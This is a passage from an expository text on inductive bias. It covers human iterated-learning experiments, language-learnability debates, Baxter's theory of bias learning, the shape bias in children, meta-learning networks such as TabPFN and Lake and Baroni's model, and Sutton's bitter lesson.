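In an experiment published in 2007 by Griffiths, Michael Kalish and Stephan Lewandowsky, people learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. Each person saw 50 examples and then predicted the heights for 50 widths, half of them new. These predictions became the next person's examples, forming a chain. There were 32 chains of nine people. In a quarter of them, the first person saw heights that rose in a straight line with width. The other chains started with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

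By the end, 28 of the 32 chains were producing a rising straight line. Three others had settled on a falling line, and one had not settled. The result suggests that people have a strong bias towards rising lines and a weaker one towards falling lines. It agrees with earlier experiments, in which people learned rising lines fastest.

Chains reveal the prior more slowly when each learner sees more data. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, derived this for learners who estimate an average. If the prior is as spread out as the individual examples, a learner who sees m examples gives a weight of m/(m + 1) to the examples' average and the rest to the prior. After five learners, about 3% of the starting data's influence remains if each learner sees one example, and 62% if each sees ten.

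They then started 15 human chains with a falling line. All five chains in which people saw four examples switched to a rising line within ten generations. Of the ten chains in which people had 40 training trials, six still had not switched after eleven generations. Repeating four examples ten times each preserved the falling line about as well as showing 40 different ones. A researcher who stopped those six chains at that point might wrongly conclude that people prefer falling lines.

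Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, used chains within one person to test Mozer and colleagues' proposal. They asked 35 people to make 20 predictions about each of several quantities. After the first question, each new question used a random number between zero and the person's previous answer about that quantity.

Someone who predicts life spans from only two remembered deaths, at ages 70 and 89, should soon start repeating the same answer. Asked how long a man of 50 will live, this person answers 70. The next man's age is set below that answer, so the prediction is 70 again, and so on. A Bayesian who samples from the posterior should keep giving varied answers, whose distribution follows the prior.

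People's later answers were closer to the Bayesian model's predictions than to the two-memory model's for four of the six quantities analysed. For film takings, the typical gap between the predicted and observed distributions was about $35 million for the Bayesian model and $125 million for the two-memory model. The two-memory model did slightly better on lifespans and poem lengths, so the evidence against it is strong overall but not uniform.

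### When biases hold back innovation

If transmission pulls ideas towards what people already expect, it could pull them away from better solutions. Thompson and Griffiths (2021) tested this in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* with 1,250 people who designed arrowheads for a virtual hunt by adjusting the length and width.

They first measured the bias using 25 chains of ten people. Each person saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and redrew it from memory. The average result, which estimates the mean of the prior, was 107.5 pixels long and 103.2 pixels wide.

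The other 1,000 people also worked in chains of ten, with 25 chains in each of four environments. Each person redrew the inherited arrowhead, tested four variations and then submitted a final design. The score fell smoothly with distance from the best design, which was worth 1,000 points. Only the position of the best design differed between environments:

| Best length and width (pixels) | Distance from the prior mean: length, width | Mean score |
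|---|---|---|
| 115, 115 | 7.5, 11.8 | 950 |
| 115, 75 | 7.5, 28.2 | 934 |
| 75, 115 | 32.5, 11.8 | 883 |
| 75, 75 | 32.5, 28.2 | 856 |

Scores were lower where the best design was further from people's expectations, although the difference between the last two environments was not statistically significant. The chains stopped improving after about three generations, when the average design had moved only about a third of the way from the prior mean to the best design. Simulated learners who copied without this bias reached the best design in all four environments.

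In Thompson and Griffiths' model, each person's experiments move the design towards the optimum, and each act of copying moves it back towards the prior. The chains stall when the two movements cancel out. People who experimented still did better in every environment than those who had only copied, so the bias limited learning without preventing it. The task was deliberately simple, and each person could inherit only one design. With several designs to choose from, people might be able to correct for a shared bias.

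Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave people that choice in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*. Their 480 participants fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 points respectively. Only the number of plants fed affected the yield, so the best solution was one blue nutrient per plant. From the second generation on, each person saw the scores and written advice of three predecessors and chose one to learn from.

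Scores rose by about 17 points per generation when the plants were grey, but did not improve significantly when they were coloured. Many people matched the nutrients to the plants by colour, for example by giving a purple plant both red and blue, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. People with coloured plants chose the highest-scoring predecessor 78% of the time, slightly more often than people with grey plants did. But they tried fewer different solutions, so there were fewer good ones to choose from.

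A good solution supplied from outside may not last if it conflicts with people's biases. In the experiments in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm gave people accurate solutions of this kind. These solutions soon disappeared as people copied one another, unless the algorithm supplied them repeatedly.

### When a simple rule predicts better

A bias toward ignoring useful information can also improve predictions. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued this in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), using a rule called *take-the-best*. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using the rule checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, which might be whether a city is a capital. They choose a city based on the first clue that distinguishes the two and ignore the rest.

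In an earlier comparison on 20 real-world problems, linear regression, which weighs all the clues, got 77% of the training cases right but 68% of new ones. Take-the-best got 75% of the training cases right and 71% of new ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute the difference to the simple rule's lower variance.

The advantage depends on how the clues are related to the answer. If the correct weights for three yes-or-no clues are 4, 2 and 1, the first clue outweighs the other two together, so take-the-best always agrees with the correct weighted sum. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, it wrongly picks a city with only the first clue over a city with the other two, and more data won't correct this error.

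Ignoring information completely is also rarely the best policy. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, showed that take-the-best is the limit of a Bayesian model as its prior becomes infinitely strong, and that priors of intermediate strength usually predicted better. The success of simple rules is therefore good evidence that a bias helps, but weaker evidence that it should be absolute. It also doesn't show that people use these rules.

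### The poverty of the stimulus

A long-running dispute about human inductive bias concerns how children learn grammar. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could learn this as "move the first 'is'" or as "move the 'is' of the main clause". The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", and the second produces the correct question, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

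The linguist Noam Chomsky used examples like this to argue that children have innate knowledge of language. The *poverty-of-the-stimulus* argument can be set out as follows:

1. Children reliably learn the main-clause rule.
2. Nearly all the sentences they hear fit both rules.
3. Adults don't reliably correct them, so children learn almost entirely from correct examples.
4. A learner without a bias can't choose between rules that fit the same data.
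5. Children therefore have a bias that favours the main-clause rule.
6. This bias is innate and specific to language.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made various mistakes but never moved the wrong "is". The fourth premise follows from Mitchell's futility argument.

The third premise is less of an obstacle than it seems, because correct examples can be evidence against a rule that allows too much, as in the earlier case of strong sampling. If one grammar allows twice as many equally common sentences as another, ten sentences allowed by both will favour the narrower one by about 1,000 to 1. Griffiths and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic models of cognition* that the difficulty of learning from correct examples alone has sometimes led to strong claims about innateness.

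The first four premises support the fifth, but the sixth also requires that no general bias, and no bias learned from other sentences, could lead children to the same rule. Griffiths notes that a prior can include experience from other domains as well as innate constraints. Some biases, such as children's tendency to apply a new noun to objects of the same shape, develop with experience.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier tested the missing premise in *The Learnability of Abstract Syntactic Principles* (2011). Their Bayesian learner could represent both grammars that build sentences word by word and grammars that group words into nested phrases. It learned from sentences adults spoke to a young child, with each word replaced by its part of speech. Simpler grammars did best on a small set of the most common sentence types, but a phrase-based grammar did best on the full collection. That grammar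 could also produce the correct form of the complex question, although the data contained no examples of that form.

This shows that an ideal learner could discover phrase structure from ordinary speech without an innate preference for it. But the learner could already represent phrase-based grammars and knew the parts of speech. Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, also object that knowing a sentence has phrases doesn't explain why the question rule refers to them. A child could know the phrases and still move the first "is" to form a question.

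Neural networks with fewer built-in assumptions have had more difficulty. In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of speech to children and tested how the networks formed questions. The networks' output fitted the first-"is" rule better than the main-clause rule. But the networks learned from text alone, while children also learn from what speakers mean, so the result doesn't show that the missing bias is specific to language.

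### Impossible languages

Chomsky and others have argued that language models tell us little about human learning because the models could learn *impossible languages* just as easily as real ones. An impossible language has rules that no human language uses, such as placing a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of it, including some with shuffled or reversed sentences and some with rules that depend on counting words. The model learned ordinary English more efficiently, as measured by *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

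Tests on other languages gave weaker results. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang and colleagues used 12 languages and found that GPT-2 could mostly distinguish a real language from altered, impossible versions of it. But some impossible languages were easier for it to learn than some real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv and colleagues tested a wider range of languages and alterations. In most cases, the model learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

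These experiments refute the claim that such models learn every language equally easily, but they don't show that the models share human biases. Shuffling words removes local patterns that almost any next-word predictor would use, so a model's difficulty with shuffled text is weak evidence about grammar. Rules that count words are a better test, because they are regular and easy to state but absent from human languages. Even if a model learned them easily, the human bias against them might not be innate, because limits on memory or the demands of communication could also keep such rules out of real languages.

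### Fodor's puzzle and latent hypotheses

Whatever biases children have, they can learn a grammar only if they can represent it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor extended this point to all concepts. He argued that if people learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it, they must already have the concept to form those hypotheses. Fodor concluded that any concept we can't build out of others must be innate, and he thought this included most concepts expressed by a single word, even "carburetor".

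Perfors answers by distinguishing the *latent* hypothesis space, which contains every hypothesis a learner could represent, from the *explicit* space, which contains those it is considering. An English typewriter with unlimited paper can produce *The Tempest*, but nobody can read or edit the play until someone types it. Likewise, a learner in the five-feature world who can combine features with "and", "or" and "not" can represent all 4.3 billion concepts, but may have considered only a dozen.

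On this account, learning brings hypotheses into the explicit space and tests them, but never adds any to the latent space. If a process could add new hypotheses, everything it could produce would already belong to a larger latent space, unless the hypotheses appeared at random, with no rule to explain them. Perfors therefore considers Fodor's conclusion true but trivial, since "carburetor" is innate only in the sense that a human brain can represent it.

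Fodor's argument also assumes that a concept we can't define using other concepts has no parts. Perfors replies that its parts may be on a different level, where we can't consciously inspect them or put them into words. Similarly, the typewriter produces documents by combining keystrokes, not other documents.

Every learner has a built-in hypothesis space, so assuming one doesn't make a theory of learning nativist. Theories differ in how large the latent space is, how strongly the prior favours some parts of it, and how the learner searches it. Two children who can represent the same grammars could still learn different ones if one child's search begins with rules about word order and the other's with rules about phrases.

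## Learning an inductive bias from related tasks

A child who starts the search for a grammar with rules about phrases may have learned to do so from earlier learning tasks. A learner that meets many tasks can look for a hypothesis that solves each one and, at a higher level, for a hypothesis space or prior that suits them all. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. If the higher-level search succeeds, the learner needs fewer examples for the next task.

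### Programs that extended their own language

Early concept-learning programs had a fixed hypothesis space and failed if the target concept was outside it. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) equated a program's bias with the language in which it could describe concepts. If the examples are labelled correctly but no description in the language fits them all, the language must be unsuitable, so they proposed that the program add a term to it.

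In the five-feature world, suppose the target is "red or metal" and the learner can express only conjunctions. The members 10111 and 01000 differ in every position, so only ????? fits them both, and the non-member 00111 rules that out. The learner could add a sixth feature that is 1 when an object is red or metal. Exactly one conjunction would then fit the examples, the one that requires only the new feature. The hypothesis space would grow from 243 concepts to 270, whereas allowing "or" between any two conjunctions would add thousands. The learner could also reuse the new feature in later tasks, such as learning "heavy, and either red or metal".

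It is hard to know which term to add. "Either 10111 or 01000" also fits these examples, but it would be useless for anything else. Utgoff and Mitchell worked through a harder case by hand, in which a program learns when to use a particular method of integration. To integrate cos⁷x, the method sets one cosine aside, rewrites the remaining cos⁶x as (1 − sin²x)³ and substitutes u = sin x. This leaves the polynomial 1 − 3u² + 3u⁴ − u⁶, which is easy to integrate. The method also works for cos⁵x but not for cos⁶x, because setting one cosine aside leaves cos⁵x, which can't be rewritten as a power of 1 − sin²x in the same way. The program's language had terms for single numbers and for integers in general, but no term that covered 5 and 7 and left out 6.

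One repair is to add the term "5 or 7". Another is to trace the solution backwards to find what each step required. The last step requires a polynomial, so the power of (1 − u²) must be a whole number. If the original power is c, the power of (1 − u²) is (c − 1)/2, which is whole only when c is odd. This gives the new term "odd integer". Utgoff and Mitchell prefer this repair because it covers more cases and is backed by a proof that the method will work in them. They also thought such analysis was usually too difficult to replace learning from examples.

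Utgoff's *Adjusting Bias in Concept Learning* (1983) described a program that adjusted its bias, and STABB (Shift To A Better Bias) followed in 1986. These programs mainly repaired the bias for the current problem. VBMS (Variable Bias Management System), which Larry Rendell and colleagues introduced in 1987, came closer to learning a bias from many tasks. According to Gordon and desJardins, its training examples were themselves learning problems, and it learned from them which biases suited each kind of problem.

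A program that shifts its bias could in principle be rewritten as a program with one complicated fixed bias. Gordon and desJardins concede this but defend a separate level for biases on practical grounds. Suppose each instance has 200 features and an engineer knows which 50 matter. With a separate level, the engineer can mark those 50 features. Without it, the engineer has to mark every relevant hypothesis or rewrite the code that generates hypotheses.

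### Baxter's theory of bias learning

None of this work told a designer how many tasks a program would need before it could trust a learned bias. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gave the first general answer. The main assumption is that tasks come from an *environment*, a fixed probability distribution Q over possible tasks. For example, one environment might contain all the problems of telling one handwritten character from the others. The learner draws n tasks at random from Q and gets m examples of each. It also has a family of hypothesis spaces to choose from, and its aim is to find the space H with the lowest value of

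$$\text{er}_Q(H) = E_{P \sim Q}\left[\min_{h \in H} \text{er}_P(h)\right]$$

Here er_P(h) is the error of hypothesis h on task P. The formula takes the best hypothesis in H for each task and averages the errors of these hypotheses over the environment. A space scores well if it contains a good solution to nearly every task that is likely to come up.

A finite case shows why learning tasks together saves examples. Suppose objects have 1,000 yes-or-no features and every task is to learn a conjunction. All the conjunctions in the environment use only features from the same set of ten, but the learner doesn't know which ten. The family therefore has N ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 spaces, one for each way to choose ten features, and each space contains 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions.

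The learner must find one space that contains a perfect fit for every task. A choice consists of a space and one hypothesis from it for each task, so there are at most N|H|^n choices. If the n hypotheses have an average error above ε, they fit all nm examples with a probability below e^(−εnm). The argument that gave the earlier bound for a single task now gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

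The cost of finding the right space, ln N, is divided among the tasks. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the numbers are:

| Tasks learned together | Examples of each task that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 680 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 100 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 111 |

The number never falls below 110, however many tasks there are, because the learner must still learn a separate conjunction for each task. The guarantee covers the average error over the n tasks, so the learner may do badly on a few of them.

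The chosen space must also generalize from the tasks the learner has seen to those it hasn't, so tasks take the role that examples have in ordinary learning. Suppose the learner could tell for certain whether a space contains a solution to a task. A space that lacks solutions for more than 10% of the tasks in the environment would contain solutions to all of n random tasks with a probability below 0.9^n, and about 570 tasks would be enough to rule out all such spaces with 95% confidence. If the learner has found the right ten features, it needs 140 examples for a new task instead of 680.

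Baxter proved results of this form for infinite spaces and for tasks with no perfect solution. The main application is a neural network whose early layers compute k features for all the tasks, while each task has its own weights for combining them. If the early layers have W weights, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

$$k + \frac{W}{n}$$

for a fixed accuracy. Leaving out the constants, a network with 20 features and 100,000 weights needs about 100,000 examples to learn one task, 120 examples per task to learn 1,000 tasks, and 21 per task to learn 100,000. Once it has learned the features, a new task needs only about k examples. If the tasks share no adjustable features, W is zero and learning them together saves nothing.

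This is an upper limit, so fewer examples might be enough. For networks whose units output only one of two values, Baxter also proved a lower limit of nearly the same form, so for those networks the reduction in examples is real. The theory also guarantees good features for new tasks after training on a number of tasks proportional to W, but Baxter could not show that so many are needed. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights.

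The guarantee also covers only the average error over tasks in the environment. If the best hypothesis in the chosen space for each new task has an average error of 2%, the error could still be 10% or more on up to a fifth of those tasks. The guarantee also requires new tasks to come from the same environment as the old ones, which past tasks can't establish, as argued earlier for learned biases.

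The designer also has to choose the family of hypothesis spaces, and Baxter calls this choice the learner's *hyper-bias*. If the family consists of one space containing every possible function, the learner can't learn a bias. If no space in the family suits the environment, more tasks won't help. Baxter argues that the hyper-bias is often easier to choose than the bias itself. A designer who doesn't know which features matter may still be confident that the tasks share a few features, and can use a network to search for them.

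*A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* treats the environment as the true prior over tasks. Learning several tasks together helps only if the learner is uncertain about this prior, because once the prior is known, one task provides no information about another.

Later researchers have filled some of the gaps. According to *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023), Baxter's argument needs enough examples of each task to learn that task accurately once the features are known. The paper proves guarantees for learners that get fewer examples. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) traces later theories back to Baxter's model. These include work on linear regression tasks that share a small set of features, which now have efficient algorithms as well as bounds.

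### Bags of marbles

Psychologists have used the same two levels to explain how children acquire some of their biases. Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", introduced the term *overhypothesis* for a hypothesis about what more specific hypotheses will be like. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) models how people could learn overhypotheses from data.

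Their main illustration uses bags of black and white marbles. Suppose you draw one black marble from a new bag. If the other bags you have seen were each all black or all white, you will expect the rest of this bag to be black. If those bags each held both colors, you can infer little from one marble. The earlier bags have different contents from the new one, but you can learn from them how much color tends to vary within a bag.

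In the model, β is the average share of black marbles over all bags, and α measures how mixed each bag is. A learner who has drawn one black marble from a new bag expects the next to be black with probability

$$P(\text{black} \mid \text{one black}) = \frac{1 + \alpha\beta}{1 + \alpha}$$

This is what the learner would predict after seeing α imaginary marbles, a fraction β of them black, in addition to the real one. When β is 1/2, the probability is 95% if α is 0.1 and 52% if α is 20.

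The learner infers α from the other bags. Suppose it considers only the values 0.1 and 20, and draws ten marbles from a bag, all black. This has a probability of 0.436 if α is 0.1 and 0.0046 if α is 20, so a single bag favours the lower value by about 95 to 1. A second bag with ten white marbles raises the odds to about 9,000 to 1. The two bags leave β near 1/2, so the learner still can't predict the next bag's colour, but it will be almost sure after drawing one marble from it.

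The learner can become confident about bags in general while knowing almost nothing about a particular bag. But it must start with a prior over α and β. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, and offer their model to explain how the others are learned.

A learned overhypothesis can also change which data a learner looks for. Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, describe a child who uses a small lamp to find out which batteries in a drawer are good. If one good battery is enough to light the lamp, the child should test them one at a time. If the lamp needs two, the child learns nothing from testing a single battery and should test pairs. A child who has learned from earlier circuits that lamps usually need two batteries will start with pairs. Jiang and Lucas propose that people sometimes choose tests to learn about such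 general rules, even if this slows their learning about the batteries at hand.

### Teaching children the shape bias

The best-studied overhypothesis in children is the *shape bias*. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and says, "This is a dax." The experimenter then shows the child three more objects, one that matches the first in shape, one in colour and one in texture, and asks for the dax. By the age of two, children usually choose the object with the same shape.

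Each category corresponds to a bag in the marble model. Cups vary in colour but much less in shape, and so do chairs and spoons. A child who has learned the names of several such categories could infer that shape varies little within a category, and then generalize a new name from a single example.

If children learn the shape bias this way, teaching them categories whose members share a shape should make it appear earlier. Smith, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002) with 17-month-olds, who don't yet show a strong shape bias. Over nine weeks, the children repeatedly played with unfamiliar objects and heard their names. Objects with the same name always had the same shape.

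The trained children went beyond the names they had been taught and concluded that only objects with similar shapes share a name. They also began to learn object names outside the laboratory much faster than before. A second experiment replicated these results, which depended on both the names and categories that were consistently organized.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Children with a stronger shape bias also have larger vocabularies, but either could cause the other, or general development could cause both. Here the researchers supplied the training, so it probably caused the faster learning. The study doesn't show that children normally acquire the bias this way, since ordinary households don't provide such tidy sets of objects.

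The explanation also assumes that children can already see what different chairs have in common, which is less obvious than the colour of a marble. In *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning*, Yee, Jones and Smith (2012) tested whether this ability develops before the shape bias. They showed 55 children aged 18 to 24 months simplified models of familiar things, each made from two to four plain blocks, and followed ten other children for up to six months. Children generally recognized the simplified models before they showed the shape bias. They seem to learn to represent overall shape before discovering that names depend on it.

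### Changing where training starts

A neural network can acquire a bias from related tasks through its starting weights. In the earlier model with one weight, each training step covers half the distance to the best value. Suppose the tasks in an environment have best values of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the learner is allowed only one training step per task. Starting each task at 0 leaves an average squared distance of 25.5 from the best value, compared with 0.5 when starting at 10.

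Meta-learning can find such a starting point by gradient descent. An inner loop trains the network briefly on each task, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights to improve the inner loop's results. In 2018, Erin Grant and colleagues showed that this procedure can be interpreted as learning a Bayesian prior centred on the starting weights. Like any prior, the learned one is a disadvantage when a task is unusual. If the best value is −5, a learner that starts at 10 is still 7.5 away after one step, but it would have been 2.5 away if it had started at 0.

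McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used this method to give a neural network a prior they had written in advance. They began with a Bayesian model of how people learn *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as the set c, cc, ccc and so on. They drew many languages at random from the model's prior and used them as tasks for meta-learning. The network could then learn a new formal language from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, and it had acquired a bias towards *recursive* structure, in which a pattern can contain another pattern of the same kind.

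The network has no built-in grammar and represents its knowledge only as numerical weights, so a learner doesn't need grammars to have a bias that psychologists describe with them. The network could also learn from millions of words of English, a dataset too large for the Bayesian model. On that dataset, its advantage over an ordinary network was small, as expected when there is enough data to outweigh a prior.

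### Training on invented datasets

Another method trains a network to take a whole dataset and a new case as input and predict the label of that case. During training, the network receives a different dataset each time. After meta-learning, its weights stay fixed, and it learns a new task only from the examples in its input.

This means a designer can build a prior by writing a program that generates tasks. The mixed learner in the five-feature world gave half its prior to conjunctions and half to all concepts. A designer could draw concepts at random from that prior, label a few random objects with each, and train a network to predict the label of another object. To minimize its average loss, the network has to assign each label its probability given the examples. After the three examples used earlier, the best prediction for an unseen object beginning with 1 is the mixed learner's 51.6%.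 A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the Bayesian answer without listing the hypotheses.

TabPFN applies this method to data tables, such as medical records, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained its second version on about 130 million synthetic datasets. A program produced each dataset from a random network of causes and effects. Some effects followed smooth functions and others the step-like rules of decision trees, so the prior allowed for the abrupt changes that are common in real tables.

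TabPFN classified datasets of up to 10,000 rows more accurately in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. Its developers released version 2.5, which handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, in November 2025. They report that on small and medium-sized classification datasets, it always beat XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, with default settings.

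These results suggest that the invented datasets resemble real tables closely enough for the prior to be useful. The prior is also easier to change than a network's architecture, since a designer who expects a certain kind of pattern can add it to the generator. But nobody can easily check which assumptions are built into the trained network's predictions for a particular table, and the network only approximates the generator's prior.

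### A network with human biases

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used invented tasks to give a network some of the biases that people show. They first measured those biases. In one experiment, 25 people saw 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles. Some words stood for a circle of one colour, and others modified or combined the words around them. The participants then had to produce the right circles for ten new instructions.

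Participants were right 80.7% of the time. About a quarter of their errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle, even when the word was a modifier. They also tended to keep the circles in the same order as the words. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples, and most followed both patterns. Nearly all gave each instruction a different answer, a third bias that children also show when they learn words.

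Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on a stream of small tasks, each with a new random grammar. Most of the target answers followed the grammar, but some contained the kinds of errors people make, at about the rate people make them. For the guessing task, they trained the network on people's guesses.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to new instructions | 80.7% | 82.4% |
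| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Guesses that gave each word one circle | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Guesses that kept the order of the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Guesses with a different answer for each instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |

Some of this agreement was built in, because the researchers put human-like errors into the training data. A model with explicit grammar rules and the same biases predicted people's answers to the new instructions about as well as the network did. The network predicted the guesses clearly better than that model, even for people whose answers it hadn't seen in training, perhaps because it could pick up patterns the researchers hadn't named.

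Lake and Baroni stress that their network has no hand-designed inductive biases. That is true of its architecture, but they designed the random grammars and the added errors, which serve as the hyper-bias. The experiment shows that an ordinary network can have these biases, though they don't offer it as an account of how people acquire them.

### What bias does pretraining leave?

Large models usually get their bias from *pretraining*, a first stage of training on a broad collection of data. Nobody specifies this bias in advance, so researchers have to infer it from how the model behaves afterward.

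McCoy and colleagues reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a model trained to predict text should favour answers that are common in text, even when a question has only one right answer. They found this in GPT-4, a model from that year, which counted the letters in a string correctly more often when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. The number 30 appears over four times as often in ordinary text. Newer models are much better at such tasks, but the experiment shows how a prior can affect a model's answers to a problem where it ought not to matter.

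Vafa and colleagues (2025) applied the measure of bias from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to a network trained to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were very accurate. Newton's laws generate the simulated orbits, so this accuracy might suggest that the network had discovered those laws.

To find out, the researchers trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets. A learner biased towards Newtonian mechanics should need little data to find that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got a different complicated expression for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

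They found something similar in a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. It tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces on the board were different.

Baxter's theory may explain this result, because a learner that trains on a single task is likely to acquire a bias that suits only that task. Predicting a planet's next position requires only some way of continuing its path, and predicting an Othello move requires only knowing which moves are legal. If the orbit network had also trained on forces, masses and collisions, a bias towards Newtonian mechanics would have helped with all of these tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict accurately on one task without acquiring this bias, but it doesn't show that such networks can't acquire it.

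### The bitter lesson

If networks can learn their biases, designers may not need to build any in. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for something close to this in a short essay from 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. The argument has four main premises:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling, so researchers can use far more of it over time.
2. General methods, chiefly search and learning, keep improving as computation grows.
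3. Built-in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation.
4. Researchers who spend their time on one approach have less time for the other.

Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in what they know about a problem and work on general methods that can discover it. His evidence is that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs designed around human expertise lost to programs that relied on large-scale search or learning. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the trend has continued. Methods with even less built-in structure have largely replaced the convolutional networks that Sutton praised for using only convolution and a few kinds of invariance.

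One objection to Sutton's argument, raised earlier, is that more computation may not help a learner that can't get more data. Many medical and scientific datasets are small, and built-in symmetry helped Hölzl and colleagues' image networks most when training images were scarce. A supporter of Sutton's argument could cite TabPFN, which uses a great deal of computation to do well on small datasets. But it can do so only because people wrote the program that generates its training data, and that program contains knowledge about what tables are like. TabPFN is therefore a success for both general learning and built-in knowledge.

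Another objection is that the general methods have always contained some structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using criteria that its designers had tuned with help from grandmasters. A transformer applies the same weights to every part of its input. Even the networks that Bigi and colleagues trained without rotation symmetry did not depend on the order of the atoms.

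Sutton could accept these examples, since he objects only to building in complicated patterns themselves and recommends building in methods that can find them. This distinction makes his conclusion more plausible but harder to apply, because someone has to decide which structure counts as a method. The third premise is most convincing for rules based on how experts think they solve a problem, which were Sutton's main target. Rotation symmetry in physics, by contrast, is an exact fact about the world, and the evidence is mixed on whether the advantage of building it in shrinks with scale.

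The argument also depends on how long a researcher can wait. Even if a general method will eventually perform better, someone who needs a prediction this year has a fixed budget and dataset, which the first premise doesn't address. A bias that helps them now is worth having even if a later method makes it unnecessary.
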